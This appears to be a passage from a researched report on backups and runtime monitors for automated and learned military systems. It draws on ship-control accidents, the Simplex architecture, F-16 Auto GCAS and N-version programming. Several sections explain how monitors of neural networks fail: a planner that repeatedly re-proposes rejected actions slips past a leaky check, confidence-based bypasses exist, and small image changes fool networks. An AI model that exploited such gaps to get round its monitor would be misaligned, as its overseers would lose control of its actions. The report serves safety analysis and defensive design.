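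At 5:19 a.m. the captain noticed that the helmsman, the sailor at the main steering station, was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at once. The helmsman was holding one to four degrees of right rudder to stay on course against the current. The captain ordered a second sailor, at the lee helm station, to take over the throttles while the helmsman continued to steer. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* adds that the ship was not following Navy policy for congested port approaches, and that three officers had raised this with the captain.

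While transferring throttle control to the lee helm, someone accidentally transferred steering control there too. The helmsman could no longer steer and believed the ship had lost its steering. But the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concludes that steering was available throughout.

The crew then tried to slow down. The ship had a throttle for each of its two propellers, and sailors could link, or "gang", the throttles so that they moved together. The throttles were not linked at that moment, and Task & Purpose reports that the sailor at the lee helm didn't realise the right-hand propeller was still turning much faster than the left. The uneven thrust pushed the ship left, towards the tanker.

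Meanwhile the crew transferred steering control between stations. The order was the lee helm, then aft steering, then the helm, then aft steering again, according to investigators quoted by Gizmodo. Aft steering is a compartment near the stern where sailors can steer the ship when it can't be steered from the bridge. The NTSB found that a brief but significant order for left rudder came from there, turning the ship further the wrong way. Only about three minutes passed between the report of lost steering and the collision, according to GlobalSpec.

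The destroyer therefore had plenty of ways to steer, but two of its backups contributed to the collision. Backup manual mode made the accidental transfer possible, and a harmful rudder order came from aft steering. The crew was also responding to a failure that hadn't happened. A manual backup needs to show people who has control and what is broken, or they may take over at the wrong moment and make things worse.

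The NTSB mostly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design made the errors more likely, according to PassageMaker. It recommended that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. For everyday use on these ships, manual control was riskier than the computer-assisted modes, even though it sounds more cautious.

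### Back to physical throttles

After the collision, the Navy surveyed sailors about their ships' controls. According to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), a return to physical throttles was probably their most common request. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, described the touchscreens as a case of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". The Navy had no specification for the design of the bridge, so shipbuilders had a large say in it, and they replaced levers with touchscreens because they wanted to use new technology.

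A pair of physical throttles would have helped with one part of the McCain's trouble, because a sailor can see and feel when one lever is further forward than the other without reading a screen. But they would not have stopped anyone from moving the steering to the wrong station. Preventing that mistake required the missing safeguard or a crew that understood the system. The NTSB made seven recommendations, most of them about training, written procedures and rest, and did not specifically recommend physical throttles.

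The Navy planned to fit physical throttles to all destroyers with this touchscreen system, starting in the summer of 2020, and the work was still going on three years later. Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, describes sailors from USS Fitzgerald practising on the new controls in a Philadelphia laboratory because their ship would not have them until the following year. The Fitzgerald had also been in a fatal collision in 2017.

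Physical throttles will probably prevent some mistakes, but the evidence for them is mainly sailors' preferences and the analysis of one accident. Collisions are so rare that a few years without one would not show whether the throttles work. A better test would put crews through the same simulated emergencies with levers and with touchscreens, and count their errors.

### The zero that stopped USS Yorktown

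The Navy had an earlier warning about automated ship control from the cruiser USS Yorktown, which it used in the 1990s to test Smart Ship, a programme for running warships with fewer sailors. Networked computers helped the crew monitor and control the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) reports that the Navy cut the crew by 10 percent and saved more than $2.8 million a year.

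On 21 September 1997, off Cape Charles in Virginia, the software did not show that a fuel valve was closed. A petty officer tried to correct the data and entered a zero. A program tried to divide by that zero, and the database overflowed. The failure spread across the network and crashed the control consoles and 27 smaller terminals. The crew lost control of the engines, and the ship stopped.

People connected with the ship gave different accounts of how serious this was.

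| Who | How long the trouble lasted | How the ship got back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer with the Atlantic Fleet | Two days of repairs at the pier | Under tow |
| Atlantic Fleet officials | About 2 hours 45 minutes without propulsion | Not under tow |
| Commander Eric Sweigard, the captain in 1998 | About two hours to restore the network | Under its own power |
| Captain Richard Rushton, the captain until June 1997 | Two power losses of about 30 minutes each | On emergency power |

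Some of the accounts may be compatible, since a ship can be moving again within three hours and still need two days of repairs. Rushton's figure, reported in Rhea's *Smart ship* (1998), may refer to earlier failures, because he told Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) that the ship had lost propulsion twice while he was in command. The accounts of the tow do conflict. Ron Redman, an official in the Navy's Aegis shipbuilding office, partly supported DiGiorgio, saying that tugs had brought the Yorktown in several times after system failures.

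DiGiorgio blamed the crash on the Windows NT operating system, while Navy officials blamed human error. CAE, which made the control software, said in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) that its newer versions would have handled the zero. CAE had installed the Yorktown's version in eight months instead of the usual three years, and the ship had sailed without the formal testing that CAE's products normally went through. Rushton said that the team had deliberately left out the usual safeguards because the ship was a prototype.

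Whether or not Windows was to blame, a single wrong number stopped a cruiser. According to Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), sailors could reach the computers from 15 places, so they could drive the ship from almost anywhere aboard. But all 15 relied on the same network. This was a common-cause failure, which more consoles of the same kind would not have prevented. Redman said the ship had no backup systems, while Rushton pointed to its two emergency power units. Both could be right, because the units back up propulsion but not the control network.

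A sailor later explained that changing the zero to any other number restored everything, but the crew didn't know this at the time. CAE says it answered the ship's request for help within two hours and supplied a workaround, so the people who knew how to fix the problem were ashore. Rushton, however, said his crew had understood the two earlier failures and recovered quickly. The later failure may have been different, or the people who understood the system may have left.

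In an older case, a trained crew used a manual backup to recover from a real failure. Commander Craig Madsen, who supported Smart Ship, recalled in Proceedings that the engineering controls failed while he was serving on the destroyer USS Paul F. Foster, around the late 1970s. Repeated drills had taught his team how to take over by hand and in what order, and they restored everything. This account is one officer's recollection.

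For the other cruisers of the class, the Navy ordered a new control system with more redundancy. Rhea describes a network with five routes through the ship, so that a fire or explosion could cut one without stopping the rest. This protects against broken cables, but a bad number could still travel down all five routes. Preventing that requires software that rejects the number or a separate control that never receives it.

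### Smaller crews, then larger ones

A large crew is also a kind of backup. The Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Sailors, More Sensors For Navy Ships* reports that the Yorktown's cuts removed 52 jobs, including some on the damage control teams, which fight fires and plug holes in the hull. Merchant ships cross oceans with a few dozen people aboard, so automation can handle a normal voyage. But on a warship damaged in combat, the same sailors may have to fight a fire, stop flooding and run machinery by hand, all at once.

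The Navy went further with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters that it designed for a very small crew but later gave a larger one. Adding crew after a ship is built is awkward because the designers have already settled how many bunks it has and how much food and water it can carry.

It is hard to tell from the ships' later history whether the extra sailors solved the problem. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Navy ships out on future force and digital transformation* (2022) reports that by the start of 2022 the Navy was already decommissioning some relatively new Littoral Combat Ships, but a navy can retire a ship for many reasons besides its crew.

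### Why skills take longer to restore

Removing a backup saves wages or class time immediately, but the loss appears only when something else fails, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. In March 1997 the Navy's test organisation found no major deficiencies in the Yorktown's new systems and recommended them for other ships. Two days before a zero entered into the system stopped the ship, another report stated that it met all its mission requirements. The project's final report, approved less than a month after the failure, didn't mention it.

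Restoring a lost skill then depends on finding someone who still has it. When the Naval Academy rebuilt its celestial navigation course, it used materials from Tisch at the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. The first Naval Academy class to benefit was due to graduate in 2017, eleven years after the subject was dropped from the curriculum. Officers who had learned it before 2006 were still in the fleet, but unused skills fade, so not all of them could have taught it.

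The gap was much shorter at the Coast Guard Academy, which dropped celestial navigation in 2005 and reinstated it in 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A military that hands target identification to software could keep its own gap short by having a few units continue to identify targets by hand, with enough practice to teach everyone else if the software proves unreliable.

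## How does a simple fallback work beside a learned function?

Besides keeping people in practice, engineers can back up target identification software by putting a simpler program beside the learned one, with a monitor that switches between them. They have used this method since the 1990s, mostly to keep machines from falling over or crashing, and it works well for that. It gives much less protection against attacking the wrong target, because no program can check whether a truck carries soldiers with the same certainty that a short program can check whether a drone is about to hit a hill.

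### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), Sha's doctoral student, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers first used it to test new, complicated controllers on equipment they couldn't risk breaking.

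A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands, such as "turn left" or "slow down". Simplex has two. The high-performance controller, today often a neural network, does the job well, but nobody can guarantee how it will behave in every situation. The simple controller does the job less well, or only brings the machine to a halt, but engineers can prove or thoroughly test what it will do. A monitor uses a switching rule to choose between them.

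The system repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors measure where the machine is and how fast it is moving, and the high-performance controller proposes a command. The monitor works out whether the simple controller could still keep the machine within its limits if it had to take over. If so, the command goes to the motors; otherwise, the monitor blocks it and the simple controller takes over. Once the machine is well inside its limits again, the monitor can hand control back.

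The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine within its limits. Switching after the machine has crossed a limit is too late, because no controller can stop a heavy object instantly.

The monitor doesn't need to know how the high-performance controller works. For example, a fast, complicated sorting program may have bugs, but a few lines of code can check whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the check, a slow textbook method sorts the list again, so the final list is correct whatever the complicated program did. This only works because the check takes little computation and is certain to catch an error.

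### A drone approaching a boundary

Suppose a learned controller is flying a drone at 40 m/s straight towards the edge of its permitted operating area. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². The system takes half a second to react, during which the drone keeps flying at 40 m/s.

The distance it needs is the speed times the reaction time, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate:

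40 × 0.5 + 40² ÷ (2 × 5) = 20 + 160 = 180 metres

The monitor must switch to the simple controller by the time the drone is 180 metres from the edge of its area. At 170 metres, the simple controller can no longer stop the drone before the edge, even though the learned controller may be about to turn it away.

The distance changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed |
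|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 180 m |
| 40 m/s | 1.5 s | 5 m/s² | 220 m |
| 40 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 220 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 50 m |

Every extra second of delay adds 40 metres to the stopping distance. If the designers assumed a delay of half a second and the real delay is a full second, the drone has only 140 metres left when it starts to brake. It crosses the boundary at about 14 m/s and stops 20 metres beyond it. A tailwind or a heavier load that weakens the braking can also make the drone overshoot, so the designers have to use the worst braking they expect rather than the average.

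A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its simple controller would have to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at the same 5 m/s², it needs 320 metres to turn parallel to the boundary, plus the 20 metres it covers while reacting. When the fallback needs more distance, the monitor has to interrupt the learned controller farther from the boundary.

A generous margin would solve all this, but it would also cause false alarms. A needless stop takes eight seconds of braking and, if the drone speeds up at the same rate, another eight to return to full speed. The drone covers 320 metres in those 16 seconds, which would normally take eight, so one false alarm a minute would waste more than a tenth of its flying time. A drone hovering over a battlefield is also easier to shoot down than one moving at 40 m/s, so stopping for safety may get it destroyed.

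The monitor also needs a margin before it returns control to the learned controller. If it returned control as soon as the drone was one metre clear of the switching point, the learned controller might fly the drone straight back towards the boundary, and control would keep switching between the learned controller and the fallback.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16 fighter has long used a fallback of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It guards against mistakes by the pilot rather than by a neural network, so the pilot is the high-performance controller. The simple controller is an autopilot that performs a single manoeuvre.

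Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the ground, which it generates from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the terrain. This is the same boundary calculation as before, except that the boundary is the ground and the response is a pull-up instead of braking.

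The designers of the collision-avoidance system cared a great deal about false alarms. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists its three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots have to fly low, dive at targets and fly close to other aircraft, and a system that kept taking the controls would itself be dangerous. Pilots would probably also switch it off. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first pilot the system saved was making a steep strafing attack, and that it pulled him out of the dive a split second before he would have hit the ground.

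On 5 May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 G. His aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The automatic recovery system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, then the student regained consciousness and pulled up too. The instructor couldn't tell whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft until the cockpit recording showed, after the flight, that the system had engaged.

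Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly, probably because they date from different times. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an older AFRL count is 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. All three pilot counts exceed the ten lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force expected to save over the remaining life of the whole F-16 fleet.

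Counting a save depends partly on judging what would have happened without the system, and a few of these pilots might have recovered by themselves. Even so, the record is strong. Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

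The system nearly didn't enter service. It was working by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because accident data seemed to show little need for it. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data didn't include flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. He added the hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

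Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor for a weapon's learned functions, because hills don't move and people can map them in advance. It can't avoid a mast that is missing from its map.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for flight tests, is closer to the learned case. Learned software has flown it with safety pilots aboard who can take over. The pilots are both the monitor and the fallback, so the arrangement depends on how quickly they notice a problem and respond.

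### A neural network on a leash

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex systems around neural networks on two real machines. They divided each machine's single computing board into two isolated parts. The neural network ran in an ordinary Linux system, which they treated as untrustworthy. The monitor and the simple controller ran in a protected part, which alone could command the motors. The network's outputs were therefore only proposed commands, and an intruder who took over the Linux system would not have gained direct control of the machine.

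Their first machine was a pendulum that a motor had to balance upright, like a broom on a hand. The monitor combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into a single number, which was zero when the pendulum was upright and still, and one at the edge of the region from which the simple controller could definitely bring it back. The monitor switched to the simple controller at one and returned control to the network only when the number fell below 0.1. When the researchers gave the pendulum a hard push, the network made things worse, and the monitor switched in time.

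Nobody can calculate the true recoverable region exactly, so the researchers estimated a smaller region inside it. They simulated starts from points along its edge, varying the pendulum's properties by 5 percent, and the simple controller never failed. They acknowledge that this is not an absolute guarantee. The monitor should also have checked where the next command would put the pendulum, because one bad command could push it out of the region before the next check. The researchers left this step out to save computing time, and the omission caused no problems in their tests.

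Timing was still tight, because the system issued a new command every 4 milliseconds and the slowest round trip from the protected part to the network took 3.98 milliseconds. The monitor also checked that the network's outputs were recent, so a late output could trigger the fallback even if it was otherwise good.

The second machine was a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through laboratory corridors. The protected part measured distances with lidar, a sensor that uses laser light. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The rover stopped short of a wall even when the researchers commanded it to drive at about 3 m/s, its top speed. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second.

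These demonstrations used only two machines, so they don't give a failure rate. The rover was also still vulnerable to a common-cause failure, because its monitor and its neural network relied on the same lidar. If the lidar had missed the box, neither would have detected it.

Nesti and colleagues report that the fallback itself was simple but building a system around it was harder. They had to divide the sensors, ports and processor cores between the two parts of the computer, and they needed several attempts to get those parts communicating properly on the rover.

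### Checking what a car sees

In both of these machines, the fallback controlled movement. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) applies the same idea to perception, which is closer to what a weapon needs.

The work builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. A neural network drives a simulated car, and a non-learned program looks for obstacles in the lidar data. Engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for this program to be certain to detect it at a given distance, and from this the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the network ignores an obstacle that the program has found, the car brakes.

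This is safe but very cautious, because the simple program has no lane information and may stop the car for something parked in the next lane. The new version gives it the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The program then brakes hard for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

The researchers simulated the network missing an obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. They ran each test ten times.

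| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| New version | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The second column shows the effect of false alarms. There was no danger in that test, yet the older fallback stopped the car nine times out of ten. The new version stopped it three times out of ten, but took about 15 seconds to finish the route, compared with ten and a half for the unprotected network.

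When an obstacle was in its lane, the car didn't finish the route under either fallback, because the test ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulation, the safety program sent the route planner information about the obstacle and let it try again before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in that simulation.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety program may use a learned output from the network if that output is independent of obstacle detection. It must not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because one error could then cause both the detector and the program that checks it to go wrong. They count lane detection as independent. This is debatable, since a single network produced both outputs from the same sensors, and glare or a strange road surface could conceivably spoil both at once.

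The guarantee also requires that the sensors work, that obstacles stand still, and that nothing except obstacle detection has failed. If lane detection has failed too, borrowing from it adds risk. The section "How much reliability does a backup add?" covers how likely two failures are to coincide.

### When the safety argument comes to depend on the learned part

An attraction of Simplex is that engineers can retrain or replace the neural network without redoing the safety argument, which covers only the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical draft, works out when this is true and shows that a natural way to build the monitor makes it false.

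Suppose a monitor tests each action that the network proposes and wrongly passes a dangerous one 5 percent of the time. That sounds tolerable. But many learned planners respond to a rejection by proposing something else. If the planner makes ten dangerous proposals in a row, and the monitor's errors are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With 50 proposals, the chance is 92 percent. The planner doesn't have to be trying to beat the monitor, because persistence is enough. The monitor hasn't changed, but the risk now depends on how often the network tries again, so the safety argument depends on the learned part after all. (If the monitor made exactly the same mistake every time, trying again would add no risk.)

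As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor work out which actions are safe in every situation the sensors can't rule out, before it sees any proposals from the network. The network may then choose only from that set. In the boundary example, the monitor would calculate the highest speed from which the drone could still stop, and the learned controller could pick any lower speed. The number of attempts the controller makes then doesn't matter, because safety depends only on whether every action in the set is safe.

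The network must also be unable to bypass the monitor. A rule that skips the check whenever the network reports high confidence would create a bypass, and the network can report high confidence even when it is wrong.

A fallback can depend on the learned part without its designers noticing. The Pisa group made its rover's side safety zones small, because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres across. They considered this safe partly because the network could never output a speed above 1 m/s. That was true of this network, but it meant relying on a limit in the part they had decided not to trust. In another test, they doubled the network's output to imitate a cyber-attack. The monitor limited the speed near the walls and the rover got through, but the speed assumption behind the small side zones no longer held.

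### Why identification is harder

A collision is a physical event, so a program can work out from two objects' positions and speeds whether they will collide. It can't identify a hostile vehicle this way, because no equation defines one. Whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who owns it, what it carries and what the people in it are doing, and sensors don't pick up most of this.

Perception Simplex avoids the problem because it detects obstacles without classifying them. That is enough for a car, which can brake for a bin bag as readily as for a child, but a weapon can't treat all detected objects alike. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still recommends Simplex as the last layer of protection, but warns that the link between sensor data and concepts is often incomplete in open surroundings. It argues that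 better perception alone can't remove the uncertainty.

Wan and colleagues put a number on this limit. Take two situations that call for different decisions but look similar to the sensors, and add three quantities:

- the chance of allowing the action when it is wrong;
- the chance of refusing it when it is right;
- how different the two situations look to the sensors, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable.

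The total can't be less than 1, whatever method the monitor uses.

Suppose one truck carries soldiers and another carries farm workers, and their images differ by 0.3 on this scale. If the weapon may attack no more than 5 percent of the trucks carrying farm workers, it must refuse to attack at least 65 percent of the trucks carrying soldiers, because 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.65. If the images are identical, it must refuse at least 95 percent. These minimums hold for any algorithm using those images, though a better sensor might lower them if it detects a real difference between the trucks.

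Repeated attempts also raise the risk of a wrong target when a weapon checks one vehicle after another until one passes, much as they do for the planner that keeps making proposals. If the check wrongly passes 5 percent of civilian vehicles and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten civilian vehicles will pass is 40 percent.

### What a simple check can still do

Designers can still surround learned identification with non-learned checks, each of which can veto an attack.

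| Check | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside a permitted zone | Civilians inside the zone |
| Speed and course | Attacks on objects that move unlike the intended target | Civilian vehicles that move like military ones |
| Identification signal | Attacks on friendly forces that answer a coded radio challenge | Civilians without the equipment, and friends whose equipment is broken |
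| Unfamiliar input | Attacks based on images unlike the training data | Mistakes about things that look familiar |

The area check is the most reliable because it needs only a map and a position, although a false satellite signal can defeat it. People can also improve it more than the other checks by planning. If commanders can make sure that a stretch of sea contains no civilian vessels, the weapon doesn't have to recognise them. Wan and colleagues include this approach in their theory, where designers may rule out the ambiguous case in advance, but it doesn't help on a road with farm traffic.

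However, someone has to build the area check into the monitor. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty orders, such as to skip a checkpoint or enter a forbidden zone. An ordinary Simplex monitor, which watched for collisions and unsafe driving, detected none of these faults in 108 runs because the cars were still driving safely. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission within the rules raised the success rate from 44 to 73 percent and cut the rate of forbidden-zone violations from 31 to 15 percent. Even a rule that is easy to write down can therefore be hard to enforce once a vehicle is moving.

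A check on speed and course works well when the intended target moves in an unusual way. Few things other than missiles skim the sea at the speed of sound. On land the check excludes very little, because an army truck and a farm truck use the same road at the same speed.

A correct reply to an identification signal is strong evidence that a vehicle is friendly. Silence is poor evidence that it is hostile, because an ambulance or an ally with a flat battery could also fail to reply. A weapon that treats silence as proof of hostility will attack these vehicles as well as enemy ones.

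The unfamiliar-input check tries to detect inputs that the neural network isn't equipped to handle. One method compares a new image with the training data. Another runs several networks and looks for disagreement. If either method flags the image, the monitor can block the attack or ask a person. The check is worth having, but Bansal and colleagues point out that such uncertainty estimates can flag doubtful outputs but give no firm guarantee. An enemy can also try to fool these estimates. Nesti and colleagues note that changes to an image too small for people to see can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

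These checks therefore prevent some wrongful attacks, but they do not confirm that a target is the right one. A tractor passes all four if it is inside the permitted area, moves at a plausible speed, has no radio and looks ordinary.

### Holding fire, or firing by rule

When a check fails, an attack drone usually enters a safe state, such as holding fire and landing, which a simple controller can handle. The drone may miss a real target, but it can often come back later, or someone else can attack. The monitor should be quick to intervene, because a false alarm wastes time and fuel and perhaps loses the drone, while a missed alarm can kill the wrong people. The main exception is a drone protecting troops already under fire, for whom a missed attack may be as deadly as a wrong one.

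A ship under missile attack has no such safe state. Suppose its defences detect a missile nine kilometres away, flying at 300 m/s, so that it will arrive in 30 seconds. If a learned function is choosing what to shoot and its monitor detects a fault after ten seconds, the ship needs a fallback that can still shoot, because holding fire for the remaining 20 seconds would let the missile reach the ship.

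That fallback can be a fixed rule. The ship has an advantage over the drone here because its fallback can calculate how close an approaching object will pass if it holds its course, which is again a collision problem. It doesn't need to identify the object's owner or the owner's intentions. A simple rule might be to fire at anything that is flying low and faster than 200 m/s, will pass within 100 metres of the ship, and doesn't answer the identification signal. People can inspect every part of this rule and test it against recorded tracks. A program like the one behind Phalanx's automatic mode could serve as the fallback for a newer, learned system.

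A rule this crude will make mistakes. An incoming missile that weaves may not appear to be on a collision course until it is very close. The gun would also fire at a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder, because the jet meets every condition. The crew can reduce this danger by keeping friendly aircraft from approaching from certain directions.

The choice of fallback also depends on where the ship is. In a war zone, where missiles are expected and civilian aircraft have been warned away, it makes sense for the monitor to respond to a fault by switching from the learned function to the firing rule. In port or near a busy airport, the same fault should make the gun hold fire. The radar picture alone doesn't show which situation the ship is in, so the captain has to choose the fallback beforehand and change it as the ship moves.

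## How much reliability does a backup add?

A backup prevents a system failure only if the monitor detects that the main mode has failed, and the backup then works. Neither is certain, because whatever caused the main mode to fail may also disable the backup or hide the main mode's failure from the monitor.

In a hypothetical example, a gun defends a camp against small attack drones. In its main mode, a neural network finds the drones in camera images. Its backup is a simpler program that uses a second camera and aims at anything moving against the sky. The main mode fails in 5 percent of engagements, or 50 out of 1,000, and the backup fails in 20 percent.

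If the failures are independent, the backup is no more or less likely to fail when the main mode has failed. It then fails in 20 percent of those 50 engagements, so both modes fail in 10 of the 1,000 engagements, or 1 percent, and the backup prevents the other 40 failures.

But perhaps most of the main mode's failures happen in smoke, which blinds both cameras. If the backup fails in 80 percent of the cases where the main mode fails, both fail 40 times in 1,000, or 4 percent, and the backup prevents only ten failures.

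The backup's overall record doesn't reveal this difference. It may still fail 200 times in 1,000, 40 times together with the main mode and 160 times without it. In the 950 engagements where the main mode works, the backup fails about 17 percent of the time, so engineers who tested it only on clear days would think it slightly better than it is. What they need to know is how often it fails once the main mode has failed:

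chance that both fail = chance that the main mode fails × chance that the backup fails when the main mode has failed

A backup that fails more often can therefore be the better choice. A crude radar might fail in 30 percent of engagements but work as well in smoke as in clear air. If its failures are independent of the main mode's, both fail in 1.5 percent of engagements (5% × 30%), compared with 4 percent for the second camera.

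### Failures that nobody notices

So far the example has assumed that the gun always knows when to switch. If the monitor notices only 60 percent of the main mode's failures, it misses 20 of the 50, and the backup never gets a chance to help. It does take over in the other 30, and with independent failures it fails in six of them. The total is 26 in 1,000:

2% + 0.6% = 2.6%

The table shows how the result changes with the monitor and the backup.

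| Main-mode failures noticed | Backup's failure rate when it takes over | Engagements that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 80% (smoke) | 4.4% |
| 60% | 0% | 2% |
| 90% | 20% | 1.4% |

Even a perfect backup can't bring the figure below 2 percent if the monitor misses 40 percent of failures. Raising the monitor's detection rate from 60 to 90 percent helps more than replacing the backup with one that never fails.

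A more sensitive monitor will also raise more false alarms, some of which will cause failures. If the monitor switches needlessly in 10 percent of the 950 engagements where the main mode would have worked, the backup takes over 95 times and fails in 19 of those engagements. That raises the total failure rate from 2.6 to 4.5 percent. If the false alarm rate exceeds about one in eight, the gun would be more reliable without a backup.

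### The confident mistake

If the network labels a friendly helicopter as an attack drone with 99 percent confidence, the monitor cannot detect the error, because every signal it reads is the same as when the network is right. Detecting the error would require the correct label.

The network's confidence is least useful as a warning when the surroundings have changed. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, point out that a learned model's confidence is unreliable in the same situations as its answers. They work for a company that builds systems with external checks, so they have an interest in this argument, but they also cite earlier research that found uncertainty estimates get worse as inputs differ more from the training data.

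Adding a fallback therefore changes the mix of failures that remain. If the 20 unnoticed failures in the example are all confident misidentifications, they make up most of the 26 remaining failures. These are the failures most likely to kill the wrong people, because a gun usually doesn't fire when its camera is dead but does when its software has identified a target with high confidence.

Designers can try to catch confident mistakes by constantly comparing the answers of two programs, rather than waiting for a symptom. Civilian engineers already did this in the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by more than a set amount. Swedish railways ran two programs for their signals near Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. The comparison fails only when both programs make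 the same mistake, so its value depends on how often that happens.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. In the early 1980s, many engineers assumed that versions written separately would fail independently. Some argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and someone even suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

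Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students working alone wrote 27 versions, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threat, and signal whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

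The researchers then ran every version on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had already tested heavily. Six versions never failed, and even the worst got more than 99 percent of the cases right. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases. On two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed together.

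Some pairs were far worse than that average. The table compares four pairs using the published counts. The expected figures come from multiplying each pair's two failure rates.

| Pair of versions | Failures of each in a million | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
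| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

The individual success rates of two versions don't show how well one would back up the other. Version 20 was right in more than 99.9 percent of cases, but it failed every time version 8 did, so as a backup for version 8 it would have prevented no failures. Version 22 failed ten times as often as version 20, but as a backup for version 6 it would have prevented all but 15 of version 6's 1,149 failures.

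The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

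Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. The shared faults they had analysed appeared at both universities, so using two hadn't prevented them. The student with the most experience of such systems also made several of the common mistakes. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce failures of this kind.

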